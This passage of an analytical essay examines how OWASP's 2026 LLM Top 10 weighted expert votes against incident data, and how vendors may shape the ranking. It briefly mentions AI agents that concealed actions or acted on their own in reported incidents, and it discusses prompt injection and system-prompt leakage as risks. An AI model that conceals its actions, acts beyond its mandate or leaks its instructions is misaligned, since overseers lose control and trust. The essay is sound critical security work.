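The published order suggests that OWASP did not average the ranks. In Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), sensitive information disclosure is the one entry on which votes and incidents "fully agree", and it finished second overall. If both sources ranked it second, its average would be 2, and it would have finished ahead of prompt injection, which came first. Prompt injection's average would be 3.5 at best, even if it ranked eleventh by incidents, the highest rank outside the top ten. An average of ranks could still produce the published order if "agree" meant that both sources ranked disclosure fourth or lower,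 but that would be an odd way to describe an entry that finished second.

OWASP may have combined scores instead, since scores preserve the size of each lead. The table uses invented scores out of 100 to show how this could work.

| Risk | Vote score | Incident score | Combined, 75/25 | Combined, 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 95 | 5 | 72.5 | 50 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
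| Misinformation | 20 | 90 | 37.5 | 55 |

With OWASP's weights, prompt injection comes first because it leads the vote by so much. With equal weights, it comes last of the three. In this example, it loses first place if incidents count for more than about 28%, only slightly more than the 25% OWASP used. The real scores could make its lead much safer or even narrower.

Alternatively, the project leaders may have adjusted the order by hand. Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) attributes prompt injection's first place to expert opinion, which is equally consistent with an adjustment or a very strong vote. ReversingLabs reports that the balance between votes and incidents determined every final rank, which makes an adjustment less likely. The accounts by ReversingLabs, Invicti, Respan and Citadelo don't settle whether OWASP combined ranks or scores.

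Equal weights would almost certainly lower the rank of prompt injection and raise that of misinformation. Excessive agency and sensitive information disclosure would probably stay near the top, since votes and incidents both supported their high ranks. Calculating the rest of the order requires the vote and incident results for every entry. OWASP could publish these in a short table without helping attackers, and readers could choose their own weights.

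Such a table would also show how the incidents changed the rankings. Misinformation rose two places from the 2025 edition, but the vote may have changed too, so that rise doesn't measure the effect of the new data. Respan reports that the incidents lifted it "several places" above where the vote alone would have put it. Unbounded consumption rose four places, which Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* attributes to the practitioners rather than the incidents.

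### Why so few incidents involve prompt injection

OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect", writing that teams "fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine). On this view, the low count would be a poor reason to relax those defenses.

Effective defenses could well be part of the explanation for the low count, but the count doesn't show that. It would also be low if attackers rarely tried prompt injection or victims rarely noticed it. Invicti nevertheless tells readers that low counts "mean the defenses are working". If a high count is taken as evidence of a serious risk and a low count as evidence of hard work to contain it, no count could move prompt injection from first place.

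Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers' techniques are improving faster than models are learning to detect them, which doesn't fit the explanation well. If he is right, either the defence effect comes mainly from the software around the models, such as limits on what an agent may do, or it may not last.

The categories may also explain part of the low count. Prompt injection is a way of causing harm, while sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency describe what leaked or what the system was able to do. EchoLeak was both an injection and a potential leak, so a classifier that had to choose one category could reasonably have filed it under disclosure. If this happened often, prompt injection would look rare even if it had caused many of the recorded leaks.

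OWASP could test this by labelling each record twice, once for the cause and once for the result. To test whether defences explain why prompt injection is rare, it would need to compare organisations with strong and weak defences that face similar numbers of attacks. If prompt injection were equally rare in both groups, the defences would probably not be the reason.

### What the incident data counts

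Advait Patel, a security engineer, told ReversingLabs that the vote reflects what practitioners worry about and the incidents show what has caused real harm. But the incidents may not all show harm, because vulnerability databases record flaws, and researchers often find a flaw before any criminal uses it. EchoLeak, for example, has an official identifier of the kind these databases use.

Some of the "incident" evidence may come from vendors. If a security company finds and reports 30 flaws in coding assistants, those reports could enter the same databases as real attacks. The totals would then partly reflect where researchers had looked. OWASP could separate flaws from events with a known victim and publish a ranking for each.

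Raw counts also don't measure severity. Invicti gives the example of an assistant that reports a nonexistent software flaw, wasting three hours of an engineer's time. A simple count would give this the same weight as the deletion of a company's database. A large number of misinformation incidents shows that failures without an attacker are common in the records, but this isn't enough to support Mend.io's claim that the incidents show "the most expensive failures" have no attacker.

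The counts also have no denominator. According to Respan, companies contributed data on more than 2.8 million applications for OWASP's older Top 10 for ordinary web applications. OWASP can use data like that to estimate what share of tested applications have a particular weakness. The 6,639 AI records don't show how many applications were in use, so a category could grow just because more companies had adopted the kind of system it covers. Excessive agency is the most obvious candidate, because agents have become much more common since 2024.

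### The possible loop between vendors and rankings

These details suggest a loop in which vendors publish alarming findings, the findings influence experts, the experts vote for the corresponding risks, and vendors sell products labelled with the resulting list. Public documents support some of these links better than others.

| Link | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors' staff help write and review the lists | Documented | Names and employers in OWASP's announcements |
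| Vendors help fund the project | Documented | F5, WitnessAI, Evoke Security and Mondoo joined as sponsors in 2026 |
| Authors cite vendors' demonstrations | Documented for the agentic list | EchoLeak and the GitHub exploit in the launch post |
| Vendors' findings change how experts vote | Inferred | Experts read them, but nobody has measured the effect |
| Flaws that vendors find enter the incident data | Inferred, but likely | The sources include vulnerability databases |
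| Votes largely determine the order | Documented for the LLM list only | Reported 75% weight |
| Vendors sell products mapped to the lists | Documented | Respan, Citadelo and others |

Security companies benefit if customers treat the OWASP list as a set of things to buy. Respan's guide to the LLM list leads to an offer of automated attack tests that label their findings with OWASP's identifiers. Citadelo sells penetration tests "aligned with" the 2026 edition. Mend.io argues that whoever writes code with AI shouldn't also check it, and lists its own checking products. OWASP also publishes a directory of AI security products. None of this is improper, and a customer who needs a test may find a shared set of labels helpful.

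The influence of vendors' findings on experts' votes matters most for the ranking, but it is also the hardest link to establish. For example, in June 2026, Microsoft added a failure to its taxonomy in which an agent reveals its tool names, the structure of its system prompt or the workings of its memory. Microsoft based the update on its red team's work and warned that such leaks make later attacks much easier. Two months later, OWASP widened its entry on leaked system prompts to include tool descriptions and other hidden material, and gave a similar warning.

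Two of Microsoft's red-team leaders had reviewed OWASP's agentic list, so OWASP may have taken the idea from Microsoft. It may instead have reached the same conclusion from the same attacks, or started its revision before June. Sotiropoulos and colleagues note that Microsoft's work on agent failures refers to an earlier OWASP document, so influence also runs in the other direction. When the two agree, readers should not count this as two independent findings.

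The same applies to the voters. Before looking at the 2026 list, Eric wrote down the three risks that seemed most important: prompt injection, excessive permissions and revealing too much information. These are OWASP's top three. This match may show that the ranking is sensible, but it would also happen if everyone in the field had read about the same attacks.

The formula that discounts near-identical attacks works for opinions too. Suppose 300 people vote and their errors have a correlation of only 0.1, because they follow the same news and attend the same conferences. Their average is then about as informative as that of

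300 / (1 + 299 × 0.1) ≈ 10

independent voters. The correlation is invented, but the example shows why "hundreds of experts" may be weaker evidence than it sounds.

OWASP could examine vendors' influence by publishing separate vote results for people who work at security companies, people who build AI systems and people who only use them. If all three groups produced similar rankings, commercial interest would be a less convincing explanation for the overall ranking, although the same publicity could still have influenced all three.

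### The case for expert judgement

A list based only on incidents would be slow to reflect new risks, which have few incidents at first, and many people might be harmed before enough accumulated to change a ranking. Wilson told ReversingLabs that the risks on the first LLM list were purely theoretical and that 2026 was the first year with enough data to influence the decision.

The case of excessive agency supports using expert judgment in the rankings. The experts included this risk in 2023, when few companies had agents that could do much damage. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that most applications were still simple chat interfaces or single-step tools in 2024. The risk now ranks third, supported by both votes and incidents. A purely statistical list would probably have had no data on it until much later.

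The experts appear to have anticipated another kind of failure with Rogue Agents, the last entry on the agentic list. Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe it as covering misalignment, concealment and self-directed action. In the OpenAI and UK incidents seven months later, agents did things that no outside attacker had planned. These incidents show that the category was worth including before there was much evidence for it.

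Experts can also be slow to notice a problem. They ranked overreliance ninth in 2023 and its successor, misinformation, ninth in 2025. In 2026 they again put it near the bottom, although it ranked near the top based on incidents. This may be because security specialists focus on attackers, and a model can give a wrong answer without one. Vendors' simulations may reinforce this focus, since most of them measure attacks.

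OWASP's decision to use both sources is therefore sensible, and giving more weight to the vote is defensible while the incident data is so uneven. The exact split is harder to defend, because the project leaders' reasoning gives no grounds for choosing 75/25 over 70/30 or 80/20, and the invented scores show that a small change in the weights could reorder the top entries. OWASP could have shown how the order changes across a range of weights and which entries stay in place.

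The main advice in the 2026 list depends much less on the ranking. The project leaders tell developers to assume that someone will fool the model, and to build the surrounding system so that "nothing important breaks". For the office, this means letting the agent draft a payment but not send one, and giving it access only to the leases it needs. These limits would help against an injected email, a poisoned memory or an honest mistake, whichever OWASP ranks first.

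Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, agrees with this advice in principle but told ReversingLabs that many companies will respond by adding more approval steps and filters. He would prefer systems that detect failures quickly and correct themselves, which requires giving AI more freedom to act. The office has good reason to be cautious about giving AI that freedom over payments, because even a quick correction may come after the money has gone.

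### From rankings to official guidance

Government bodies are involved in OWASP's work, which can make the lists seem more official than they are. OWASP says the agentic list's review board includes representatives of NIST and the European Commission, and Vassilev calls the list "technically sound". Sotiropoulos and colleagues also quote praise from an unnamed national cybersecurity agency.

According to Invicti, an appendix to the LLM list matches each of the ten risks to entries in nine other frameworks, including two from NIST. A company that has to follow a NIST framework can use the appendix to find the relevant OWASP risk, and then perhaps a product sold under that risk's number.

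None of this shows that government guidance relies on vendors' percentages. Reviewing a list doesn't mean adopting the evidence behind it, and two documents can have matching categories even if only one uses a vendor's success rate. Vendors also send their findings to governments during public consultations, but a submission only shows what the vendor wanted officials to read. To show reliance, someone would have to find a vendor's figure in the guidance, or a recommendation that cites it, and trace it back to the original test.
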